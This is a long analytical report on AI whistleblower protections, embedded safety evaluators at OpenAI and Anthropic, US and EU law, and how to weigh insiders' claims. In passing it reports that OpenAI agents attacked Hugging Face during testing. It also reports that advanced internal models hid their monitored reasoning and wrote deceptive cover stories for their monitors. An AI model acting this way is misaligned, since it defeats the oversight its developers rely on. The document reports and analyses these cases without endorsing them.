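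OpenAI has reasons to say little. Publishing its evidence could expose the information it accuses the former employees of mishandling, and detailed accusations could lead to a defamation suit. The company also has a reasonable interest in controlling what evaluators receive. Evaluators normally agree to limits on what they see and how they protect it, and an employee who informally shares more bypasses those limits, even with good intentions. Such sharing is easy in a small field where people know each other. Balesni, for example, had been a founding member of Apollo Research, which evaluates OpenAI's models.

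But OpenAI could have explained the rule without publishing the evidence. The letter warns that if conduct that was normal in September became grounds for dismissal in October, everyone at the company has to guess what is allowed. Cautious employees will then avoid some conversations that OpenAI would have permitted. The three asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which it could do even if it was right to dismiss them.

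### What embedded assessors can see and publish

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it didn't. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as organisations whose staff would examine its work from inside. Anthropic had already given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them.

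Evaluators previously did much of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo has an interest in getting embedded access, but its argument is sound, because someone who receives only a finished model cannot tell whether anyone was monitoring it during training.

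The terms at OpenAI are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check how well the company's tests detect problems such as deception. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will see a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts of earlier runs and written arguments that a model is safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment and says its access is not "employee-like".

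Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own safety controls or those of their successors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that explanation, readers could mistake a failure to find problems for proof that none existed.

Ordinary employees can read internal discussions, overhear complaints and notice that a colleague has stopped attending a meeting, but their confidentiality agreements cover most of what they learn. Assessors may publish their findings but usually see less, because the company controls their access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that none of the four assessor organisations has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees.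 She told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", in a report that MPR News republished as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Employees and assessors would be most useful to the public if they worked together, since an employee could tell an assessor where to look. Apollo's terms make this difficult. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved for contact approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so the employee cannot tip them off in confidence. In its statement to NPR, carried by MPR News, OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can request official statements about things they learn informally. An official statement would at least put the company on record, much as a corporate deposition does, though not under oath.

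OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. It also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that exist only inside the company. The models behind the Hugging Face attack were experimental, so an assessor who found a similar danger under these terms might not be able to tell the public. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them.

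Even the wider access Anthropic gives has limits. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of part of an Anthropic risk report, with an appendix explaining the differences. But in November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers could still see METR's conclusion. A protective order can also keep discovery documents from the public, but a judge can overrule the company.

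In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's scheme because the company started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of Altman's September pledge. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

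### The January dismissal and the problem of proof

OpenAI had also fired a senior safety executive in January 2026. She had opposed the planned release of erotica on ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee and that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. According to KFGO, a North Dakota radio station, she called the accusation "absolutely false".

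Sayidali and colleagues, who write as advocates for AI whistleblowers, stress that the company fired the safety executive within weeks of her objections, and argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in her case. The timing is the weaker point because a safety executive's job is to object to things, so she will probably have raised some concern shortly before any dismissal, whatever the reason. The same timing would be more suspicious for an accountant who had complained once in ten years.

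A company seldom writes down that it is firing someone for raising a concern, so a dismissed employee usually has to build a case from indirect evidence. This includes whether the company followed its usual procedure, whether its explanation changed, and how it treated colleagues who did the same thing without raising concerns. Most of that evidence is in personnel files and managers' messages. She can demand it in discovery, but her claim must first survive a motion to dismiss.

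The company's stated reason for a dismissal may also be true but incomplete. Suppose a researcher's warning annoys her manager, who then asks for a review of every file she has opened. The review finds that she once copied a confidential document to a personal laptop. She did break a rule, but colleagues whose files nobody reviewed may have done the same. People who work with sensitive information every day are likely to make some mistake, so a manager who wants a lawful reason to dismiss one of them can often find one.

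Employers face the opposite problem, because an employee who knows she is under investigation can make a safety complaint and later claim that it caused her dismissal. If the law presumed retaliation whenever a dismissal followed a complaint, it would be hard to dismiss such an employee even if she had leaked model weights or mistreated a colleague. California's two-stage test, in which the burden of proof shifts to the employer, is meant to address both problems.

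That test helps only someone who made a protected disclosure. The January executive's objection to erotica was probably not about a catastrophic risk, so SB 53 would not cover it. She would have a better claim under section 1102.5 if she had reasonably believed that the launch would break a law, such as one protecting children, and had told a manager. If she had only called the product unwise, she would have no claim under either statute, even if OpenAI fired her for saying so.

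OpenAI had already fired two employees who had worked on safety, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak was a document of safety ideas. He said he had removed a sensitive detail and sent it to three outside researchers for comment. If so, his case resembles Balesni's, but in both cases the public has mainly the employee's description of what he shared.

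### Does telling an evaluator count as a protected disclosure?

Korbak's communications with METR were probably not protected disclosures. Even if California law governed his employment, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers disclosures to METR. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not protect what employees tell those parties.

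Korbak's lawyer could argue that METR was standing in for an internal investigator because OpenAI had asked it to investigate. This is reasonable as policy, since a company that tells its staff to cooperate with an investigation should not be free to punish them for answering honestly. But the California laws refer to another "employee" with the power to investigate, and METR's staff were not OpenAI employees. The argument would be stronger under Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 federal law on corporate fraud, which covers reports to a "person working for the employer" who has that power. But that law applies mainly to publicly traded companies and to reports of fraud, so it would not have helped Korbak.

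Balesni may have a better argument, because he says he discussed his work with managers and board members. A warning to them could be a protected disclosure if he had reasonable cause to believe it revealed a specific and substantial danger. But the letter's concern that AI companies are losing the ability to monitor their models is quite general, and a judge might want evidence about what a particular model could do if nobody could monitor it. Balesni would also have to show that his internal warnings contributed to his dismissal, but by his own account OpenAI complained about his conversations with outsiders.

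Wang's account does not clearly describe a disclosure of danger. If OpenAI used the email as a pretext, she would have to identify an earlier, legally protected report and connect it to her dismissal. Whistleblower laws protect people who report problems, but much of what evaluators learn comes from colleagues who are helping them do their work. The law generally lets employers decide how much of that help to allow.

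### Proposals in Congress

Sayidali and colleagues consider Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act the strongest federal proposal. Like SB 53, it would protect warnings about dangers that break no law, but it sets no minimum for casualties or damage. The security specialist who feared a $50 million attack on hospital billing systems would have a much better claim under this bill, though she would still have to show she reasonably believed the danger was substantial.

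The bill would protect employees who report inside the company, to regulators or to Congress. It would also stop companies from enforcing arbitration agreements that employees signed before the dispute arose. Companies prefer arbitration partly because it is private and often cheaper than a lawsuit. But it can keep evidence about a safety dispute out of a courtroom, where the public could see it. It also usually allows less discovery, which hurts a dismissed employee who needs her managers' messages to prove why they dismissed her.

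According to Sayidali and colleagues, the version that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed as an amendment to the annual defence bill would also protect contractors. That could help a self-employed tester, whom SB 53 leaves out. It might also help some embedded assessors, though an organisation such as Transluce, which accepts no payment from OpenAI and reports under its own name, is hard to classify as a contractor.

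A third proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a broad bipartisan draft with its own whistleblower section. Sayidali and colleagues credit all three proposals with a reasonable-belief standard, protection for internal and external reports, and limits on arbitration, though the draft only "to an extent". The draft is also the least settled of the three, so an employee could not safely predict what it would protect.

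None of the three appears to have become law by early December 2026. The defence amendment may have the best chance because Congress passes a defence bill every year, but negotiators often drop amendments from the final text. Presidents signed each of the last four defence bills in the second half of December.

The employers' groups that called SB 53's terms subjective could object more strongly to this broader standard, because an employee who misreads a test might send a regulator sensitive details about a model. Disclosures to journalists would be riskier, but the federal proposals do not appear to protect them.

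Neither Grassley's bill nor the amendment appears to offer rewards. Paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty, as the SEC does, would do little for people who report AI dangers, because there is no penalty to share if nobody has broken a law. Even if a developer paid SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, the whistleblower would get $300,000 at the SEC's top rate, far less than Daniel Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers. A fixed payment for useful information could work better, although any large reward gives people a reason to exaggerate.

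### The European rules

The European Union has a general whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, which member states have written into their own laws. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has extended the directive to breaches of that Act. The European Commission's AI Office has run a channel for reports about AI since November 2025.

The directive's wording seems narrower than that of Grassley's bill because it protects reports of breaches rather than dangers. But ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach, since the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The directive also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen. An evaluator who found that a company had skipped its risk assessment would have a clear claim. Her claim would be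 weaker if the company had done the assessment properly and she disagreed with its conclusion.

The directive protects more people than the American laws do. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, job applicants and people who work for suppliers. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it. If their employer then dismisses them or otherwise harms them, it must prove that it acted for other reasons. They generally cannot be held liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself.

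The directive protects a whistleblower who goes public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action in time, usually within three months. It also protects her if she goes public immediately because she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. This is close to the fourth principle of the "right to warn" letter, except that a court, rather than the employee alone, can eventually decide whether the conditions were met.

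| | Grassley's bill and the defence amendment | EU directive, applied to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What a report may concern | A substantial and specific danger, or a breach of law | An actual or likely breach, including failure to address systemic risks |
| People protected | Employees; the amendment also covers contractors | Employees, contractors, board members and others with a work connection |
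| Recipients | The company, regulators and Congress | The company and authorities; the public in some cases |
| Arbitration agreed in advance | Companies could not enforce it | It cannot remove the protection |
| Rewards | Apparently none | None |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not law | In force |

The European rules may not help an employee in San Francisco. She could tell the AI Office about a model sold in Europe, but if the company dismissed her, a European court might have no authority over a Californian employment contract. An employee in the company's Dublin or Paris office who reported the same facts would have much stronger protection.

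It is also unclear whether the directive would have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, wherever he worked. It lets a company appoint an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel, and reports to that organisation then count as internal reports. But OpenAI hired METR to investigate an attack, not to run a reporting channel. Legislators could close this gap by adding approved evaluators to the list of recipients. They would have to decide who approves evaluators and how securely evaluators must store the reports, since one that held confidential reports from several AI companies would be an obvious target for thieves.

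## What insiders saw, inferred and predicted

Whistleblower laws require reasonable grounds rather than proof, so the people who receive a report still have to decide how much of it to believe. They can start by working out whether each claim is an observation, an inference or a prediction. An employee who watched a manager cancel a safety test knows something about the company's conduct, while one who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may know no more about that risk than a well-read outsider.

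### Five kinds of statement

Suppose a company cancels the safety review of a new model. One employee gives a regulator the email that cancelled it. Another describes the meeting where the manager made the decision. A third, who was not at the meeting, repeats a colleague's account of it. Others say that managers have stopped caring about safety, or predict that the company will lose control of its AI within five years.

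| Kind of statement | How outsiders could check it | What it can show about safety conduct |
|---|---|---|
| A document handed over | Confirm that it is genuine, and look for later documents that changed the decision | What someone wrote or decided, and when |
| An event witnessed | Question others who were there, and compare calendars, messages and logs | What happened in the part of the company the speaker saw |
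| Something heard from a colleague | Find the colleague and ask how they know | Little by itself, but it tells an investigator where to look |
| A judgement about culture or motive | Ask which incidents led to it, and look for incidents that point the other way | Nothing specific until the speaker describes the incidents |
| A forecast | Examine the reasoning and the speaker's past forecasts, or wait | What the speaker believes, but not what the company did |

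Documents are usually the strongest evidence because their contents don't depend on the memory or honesty of whoever hands them over. The incorporation papers that Vox published in 2024 had Sam Altman's signatures on them, whatever the leaker's motives. But a leaker chooses what to leak. A regulator who saw an email cancelling Monday's review, but not the one moving it to Thursday, would be misled. A witness can sometimes supply what a document leaves out, such as who objected.

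Judgements about culture can be well founded, because someone who has worked at a company for years may be summing up hundreds of small observations. They are more useful when the speaker gives some of those observations. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products, but also that his team had been "struggling for compute". Lawfare points out that OpenAI had publicly pledged 20 per cent of its computing resources to that team. OpenAI's allocation records could show how much the team received, but not whether safety had taken a back seat, since every team at a fast-growing company may be short of computing resources.

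Insiders' forecasts are the hardest of their claims to check in time to act on them. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from AI that could rapidly improve itself. Newport gives this as a reason not to be surprised by such warnings. The predicted AI did not arrive within months, but that proves little about other people's forecasts, and Newport heard the story second-hand.

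### Coxon's resignation and testimony

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from very large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

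The posts were mostly judgements and forecasts. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, though he did not call it fake. He also warned that some people developing AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

Colleagues quickly confirmed that such beliefs exist. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10 per cent. His reply is good evidence of what he believes, but it doesn't show that the estimate is right. Fortune (2026) points out that more senior people had issued much the same warning at least four times since 2023. Coxon's warning differed from theirs more in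 the size of its audience than in its argument.

Coxon was more specific when he testified to the New York City Council on 5 October. He said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). Because this is a claim about conduct, an investigator could look for evidence of it in company records. Software teams normally log each change, who approved it and when, so a sample of the log would show how often someone approved a long change within a minute.

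The investigator would also need to know what the code was for, because careless review matters much less for a payroll program than for the software that confines AI agents during tests. Coxon left OpenAI before he joined Anthropic, so his first-hand observations of OpenAI are older than those of Anthropic.

Two other former insiders testified remotely under subpoena. Daniel Kokotajlo said OpenAI took days to discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He had left the company more than two years before the attack, so he could not have witnessed this, but the claim is credible because OpenAI has reportedly said the same.

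Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said he tried to stop Google's contract with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed terms and oversight measures. According to Turner, Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. The 25 pages, the date he sent them and the date of the contract could all be checked against Google's records. Turner may have relied on others for his claim that the review was still under way. He also put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", a prediction that company records could not confirm.

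Coxon thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs". The companies' replies mostly addressed this larger danger. Within days of his resignation, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). At the hearing, the companies' representatives stressed their focus on safety. When Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, asked them to quantify the risk in the worst case, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI did not know, and said it didn't matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable".

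Dwyer added that companies should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. Insiders could help check whether OpenAI meets that standard, since someone there presumably knows whether the company wrote down such a case for its latest model and who approved it.

The Council had some power to compel evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stayed away despite a subpoena, and Menin planned to go to court. But a company's representative can answer "I don't know" more easily at a hearing than at a deposition.

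### Robinson's departure from OpenAI

David Robinson had a better view of safety decisions than most employees. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches in three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He probably saw test results from many teams and knew which results were left out of the published reports.

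On 3 October, Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays the longest extracts, which TechCrunch had quoted. Robinson argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He said this "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as its systems become more capable. Readers can assess this argument without trusting him because it relies largely on public events, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

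Some of Robinson's statements describe what he experienced. He wrote that he "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely", or running nuclear reactors without accidents. OpenAI could answer by naming such a colleague, though Robinson might never have met them. He also wrote that he and his colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes. Their calendars and messages might support this claim. Both statements help explain how mistakes could happen, without identifying a specific mistake.

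The extracts contain no accusation that OpenAI left a bad result out of any of the 12 reports. There may have been no such omission, or Robinson's duty of confidentiality may have kept him from describing one. A lawyer could find out by obtaining the drafts and questioning him under oath about each deletion.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He also promised better security in research and testing, and earlier detection of worrying behaviour. Some evidence supports his first point. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of its latest Astra model that same week, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. But holding back a launch doesn't fully answer Robinson, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still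 in testing.

### The Axios report of 24 November

In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. The headline's phrase "too powerful to ever release" goes further than the article, since some of the insiders think researchers can solve the problem.

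Public events support the claim that the unreleased models are much more capable. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

Her sources' most specific safety claim is that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden the written reasoning that developers read to monitor them, or written a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An outside assessor could look for this in transcripts and records of what the models did. But the behaviour alone doesn't show that a company acted badly. To judge that, outsiders would need to know when managers learned of it and whether they kept using the model for important work without better monitoring.

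The sources also described debates about whether to keep future models inside the companies or stop training new ones. Emails and meeting notes could confirm that those debates took place. This would show that people were raising the danger, but not that executives ignored them. Several employees went further and said that executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks. Others feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which is a prediction about decisions not yet made.

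OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. In this reply, Anthropic accepts much of the technical worry but disputes the prediction about profits. It could support its claim about the delay by publishing the dates and the reason.

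Readers know much less about these speakers than about Coxon or Robinson. Someone "familiar with the internal debates" might have run the tests or heard about them from a friend, and Mills writes that some of her sources worked outside the companies. She knows who they are and can take this into account, but her readers have to rely on her judgement.

### How sincere insiders go wrong

Coxon and Robinson may both be sincere, but employees can easily be wrong about their own company because each sees only part of it. Someone in pretraining may know how his team approves code but have little idea how the security team does. Robinson had a broader view, but he depended on what other teams told him.

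Memory becomes less reliable after an accident. An engineer who learns that agents broke into Hugging Face may remember a vague worry from March as a definite warning, and may even believe she told her manager. Coxon and Robinson went public after the attack, so hindsight may have affected how they described the years before it.

A grievance can also distort an account. Turner lost an argument about the Pentagon contract, and people who lose arguments sometimes remember the winners as more reckless than they were. But he knows about the contract because he took part in that argument, and dismissing everyone with a grievance would exclude many of the people who know most.

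Financial interests can lead insiders to exaggerate risks or to keep quiet about them. Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about catastrophe because it makes their products seem powerful. Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That makes the marketing explanation implausible in his case. But a former employee may hope to build a career as a critic, and one bill before the New York City Council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay. Robinson had hired a public relations firm, but wrote that the decision to speak was his alone. Employees who still own shares have a reason to keep quiet about a scandal that could lower their value.

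Many safety researchers joined AI companies because they already thought advanced AI was dangerous. They may be alarmed by an ambiguous test result that a colleague who finds such fears exaggerated would ignore. Such beliefs influence judgements and forecasts more than they influence a claim that a review did not take place on a particular day.

Agreement among insiders is weaker evidence if they all got their information from the same place. If 25 employees have read one alarming post on an internal message board, a journalist who interviews them all may hear 25 versions of one person's account. The insiders who speak out are also not a random sample of employees. Satisfied employees seldom publish essays when they resign, reporters look for people who are worried, and Menin had specifically urged whistleblowers to testify. Two dozen people are also a small share of two companies with thousands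 of staff. But selection could also make the public record too reassuring, because the people with the most damaging information may have the most to lose by speaking.

An insider's willingness to risk money or a job by speaking is some evidence of sincerity. Coxon gave up equity he would have earned by staying two more months, and Kokotajlo had been ready to forfeit most of his wealth, which people rarely do for a story they have invented. This willingness is not evidence of accuracy, because an employee who misread a test loses as much as one who read it correctly. Someone facing a large loss might check the facts first, but then the checking supports the claim, and outsiders can ask what that person checked. The anonymous people who spoke to Mills risked their jobs if identified, but readers can't tell how much each of them stood to lose.

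### How courts deal with these errors

The Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in federal courts, address many of these problems. A non-expert witness needs personal knowledge of what she describes, usually from seeing or hearing it herself. Coxon could testify about how his own team approved code, but OpenAI's lawyers would object if he described the company's practice since his departure.

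An ordinary witness may offer an opinion only if it is based on what she perceived, helps the jury, and doesn't require specialised knowledge. A judge might let an engineer say that her manager seemed rushed, but would be more doubtful about "the culture is broken". Forecasts normally have to come from an expert, who must show that she used reliable methods and enough data. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at one in three would struggle to show that her method is reliable, because there is no record of past takeovers to test it against.

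A statement made outside the trial is hearsay if a party uses it to prove that what it says is true. Suppose an engineer testifies that a colleague told her the safety review was cancelled. The jury cannot judge whether the colleague saw the cancellation, misunderstood it or was joking, so the judge would normally exclude the remark as proof of the cancellation. The engineer could still repeat it to show that she had heard a warning. Mills's article would be double hearsay because it repeats what her sources said, and some of them may have been repeating what others said. Each of these statements would need its own exception to the hearsay rule.

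The exceptions mostly cover statements that people have less reason or opportunity to get wrong. A court can admit a company's routine records if someone with knowledge made them around the time of the events, unless signs suggest they are untrustworthy. A test log would often qualify, while a memo written to defend the company after an accident might not. Another exception covers descriptions of an event given during it or immediately afterwards. A third covers statements about the speaker's own state of mind at the time, so "I'm afraid this model will escape" can prove that the speaker was afraid.

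**Statements by the other side.** Under the hearsay rules, a company's opponent can use an employee's statement against the company if it concerned her job and she made it while she still worked there. An evaluator's message admitting that "we skipped the review" could therefore reach the jury even if she never testified. In September, Hubinger wrote on X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Because safety is his job, someone suing Anthropic could argue that this rule covers his post. Robinson published his essay after resigning, so an opponent of OpenAI would probably need him to testify in person.

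This rule can let in rumours, because most courts don't require the employee to have first-hand knowledge. In 1978, a federal appeals court held that jurors should have seen a note in which an employee of a wolf research centre wrote that a wolf had bitten a child, although he had not seen the bite. Jurors can give such a statement little weight, but may find that difficult when the company's own employee wrote it.

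Someone who offers a document must also authenticate it, which means producing enough evidence for a jury to conclude that it is what she claims. This is easy if the company handed over the document in discovery. A leaked screenshot with no sender or date is harder to authenticate, though a witness who received the original message could help.

Cross-examination deals with the remaining errors. A lawyer for Anthropic could ask Coxon which code changes he had seen go through without proper checks, how many there were, and whether he complained at the time. She could also ask about his views on AI, his plans, and any earlier statement that contradicts his testimony. Cross-examination is good at exposing poorly supported claims, but worse at exposing an honest mistake by a confident witness, especially if no document contradicts him.

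These rules control what a jury may consider. Regulators and journalists do not have to follow them when deciding what to investigate, and a rumour that no judge would admit as evidence can still be a good reason to ask for a document.

### How much an allegation should change anyone's mind

The numbers in this example are invented. Before anyone speaks, an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company skipped the safety review of a new model. One insider is in a position to know. If the company did skip the review, there is a 30 per cent chance that she will allege it publicly. If it didn't, there is a 3 per cent chance that she will allege it anyway, through error or malice.

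In 1,000 launches like this one, the company would skip the review in 200, and the insider would make the allegation in 60 of those. It would carry out the review in the other 800, and she would falsely allege that it hadn't in 24 of those. So 60 of the 84 allegations would be true, and hearing one should raise the outsider's estimate from 20 to about 71 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how often people make the same allegation when it is false. The records could contradict an insider who invents a skipped review, but an unhappy employee could complain about the culture of almost any company. If people made a vaguer complaint in 30 per cent of cases where a company had skipped a review and 20 per cent of cases where it had not, hearing that complaint would raise the estimate only to about 27 per cent.

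A second insider who independently noticed the same thing, with the same chances of speaking, would raise the estimate from 71 to about 96 per cent. If he had learned of it only from her, and was equally likely to repeat her story whether or not it was true, the estimate would stay at 71 per cent. If he sometimes spotted her mistakes, and so repeated 80 per cent of her true stories but 60 per cent of her false ones, it would rise to about 77 per cent. The number of Mills's sources who saw something for themselves therefore matters more than the total number of sources.

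An insider's silence is also evidence, but usually weak. She says nothing in 140 of the 200 launches where a review was skipped and in 776 of the 800 where it was done, so her silence lowers the estimated probability of a skipped review only from 20 to about 15 per cent. If a contract like OpenAI's old exit agreement cut her chance of reporting a skipped review from 30 to 5 per cent, her silence would leave the estimate at almost 20 per cent.

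If the law protected her so well that she spoke up nine times in ten when the company had skipped the review, she would stay silent in only 20 of those 200 launches, and her silence would lower the estimate to about 2.5 per cent. Employers worry that stronger protection will also encourage false allegations. If these tripled, from 3 to 9 per cent, an allegation would still raise the estimate to 71 per cent, and silence would lower it to less than 3 per cent. Legal protection can therefore make silence informative even if it also leads to more false allegations.

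Silence from many insiders is more reassuring than silence from a few only if each decides independently whether to speak. Ten people who signed the same contract or fear the same manager may all stay silent for the same reason. Silence also means little if nobody who would have spoken knew about the review.

The public faces a further difficulty in California, because SB 53 keeps reports to the Attorney General confidential. An official who has received no reports about a company can infer something from that, provided its employees know about the law and trust it. The public cannot make that inference because it cannot tell whether anyone has filed a report.

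## How whistleblowers' claims have held up in other industries

Nobody has measured how often AI insiders' allegations turn out to be true. The allegations are few, and most remain unresolved. Corporate fraud has a longer record, because many employees have reported it and the authorities have had time to investigate. The main studies show that employees expose a substantial share of known frauds and that regulators do well with their help, but they show much less about how many employees were wrong.

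### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. To screen out frivolous suits, they excluded cases that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. They then searched about 800 news articles per case to identify who had first prompted each exposure.

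In about 30 per cent of cases the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the other 152 cases, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 per cent, the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors 10.5 per cent, and the SEC only 7 per cent.

Some famous whistleblowers don't count under this method. Sherron Watkins became known as the Enron whistleblower, but Dyck and his co-authors credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal instead, because the scandal was already emerging when her information came out. They may have undercounted employee whistleblowers, since some could have secretly tipped off a journalist or a short seller.

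Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. This matters most in industries that bill the government heavily, such as healthcare. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for other differences between industries, but judging by the percentages, the sample probably contained fewer than two dozen healthcare cases.

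The successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. Employees elsewhere mostly took the risk without such a reward. Of all the named employees, 82 per cent said their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. The study found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led more employees to come forward.

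Large rewards could also attract false claims. In an earlier version of the study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) found that rewards helped to expose fraud without increasing frivolous suits. Nguyen and Perez (2018) examined state laws that strengthened the rewards for reporting fraud against Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. They found no increase in the number of whistleblower suits and no change in their quality. Perhaps the federal reward had already persuaded most of the people who would report fraud for money.

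None of this shows how often whistleblowers are right. Dyck and his co-authors removed the weak cases, so their sample would include few employees who accused an honest company. Even the cases they kept are only alleged frauds, because companies almost always settle such suits without admitting wrongdoing.

### What happens when regulators use the information

*The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015) examined all 1,133 actions that the SEC and the Justice Department brought over misleading accounts between 1978 and 2012. Whistleblowers had complained in 145 of them. In those cases, penalties against companies were about $77 million higher on average than in otherwise similar cases, and prison sentences for employees were almost 22 months longer.

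Whistleblowers may be more likely to come forward about worse frauds. To allow for this, the researchers controlled for signs of severity, such as how far the share price fell when the news broke and how many top executives the authorities accused. They could not control for factors such as how blatant the fraud looked to people in the office. The draft also found that cases with whistleblowers took about ten months longer in total. The published version, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, reports that regulators started proceedings sooner when whistleblowers were involved.

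The study covers only complaints linked to an enforcement action, so its results would have been the same no matter how many baseless complaints regulators had received.

Research on Medicare, the public health programme for older Americans, uses evidence that doesn't depend on what regulators chose to pursue. The economist Jetson Leder-Luis combined Justice Department data on whistleblower suits with Medicare billing records from 1999 to 2016 to study four groups of suits over similar conduct. *New Economic Study*, on the law-firm site whistleblower.law, reports that the government saved about ten times what it received in settlements, though the firm has an interest in presenting whistleblowers favourably. A fall in billing after a lawsuit is some evidence that the earlier bills were improper, but hospitals may also stop providing legitimate care out of caution.

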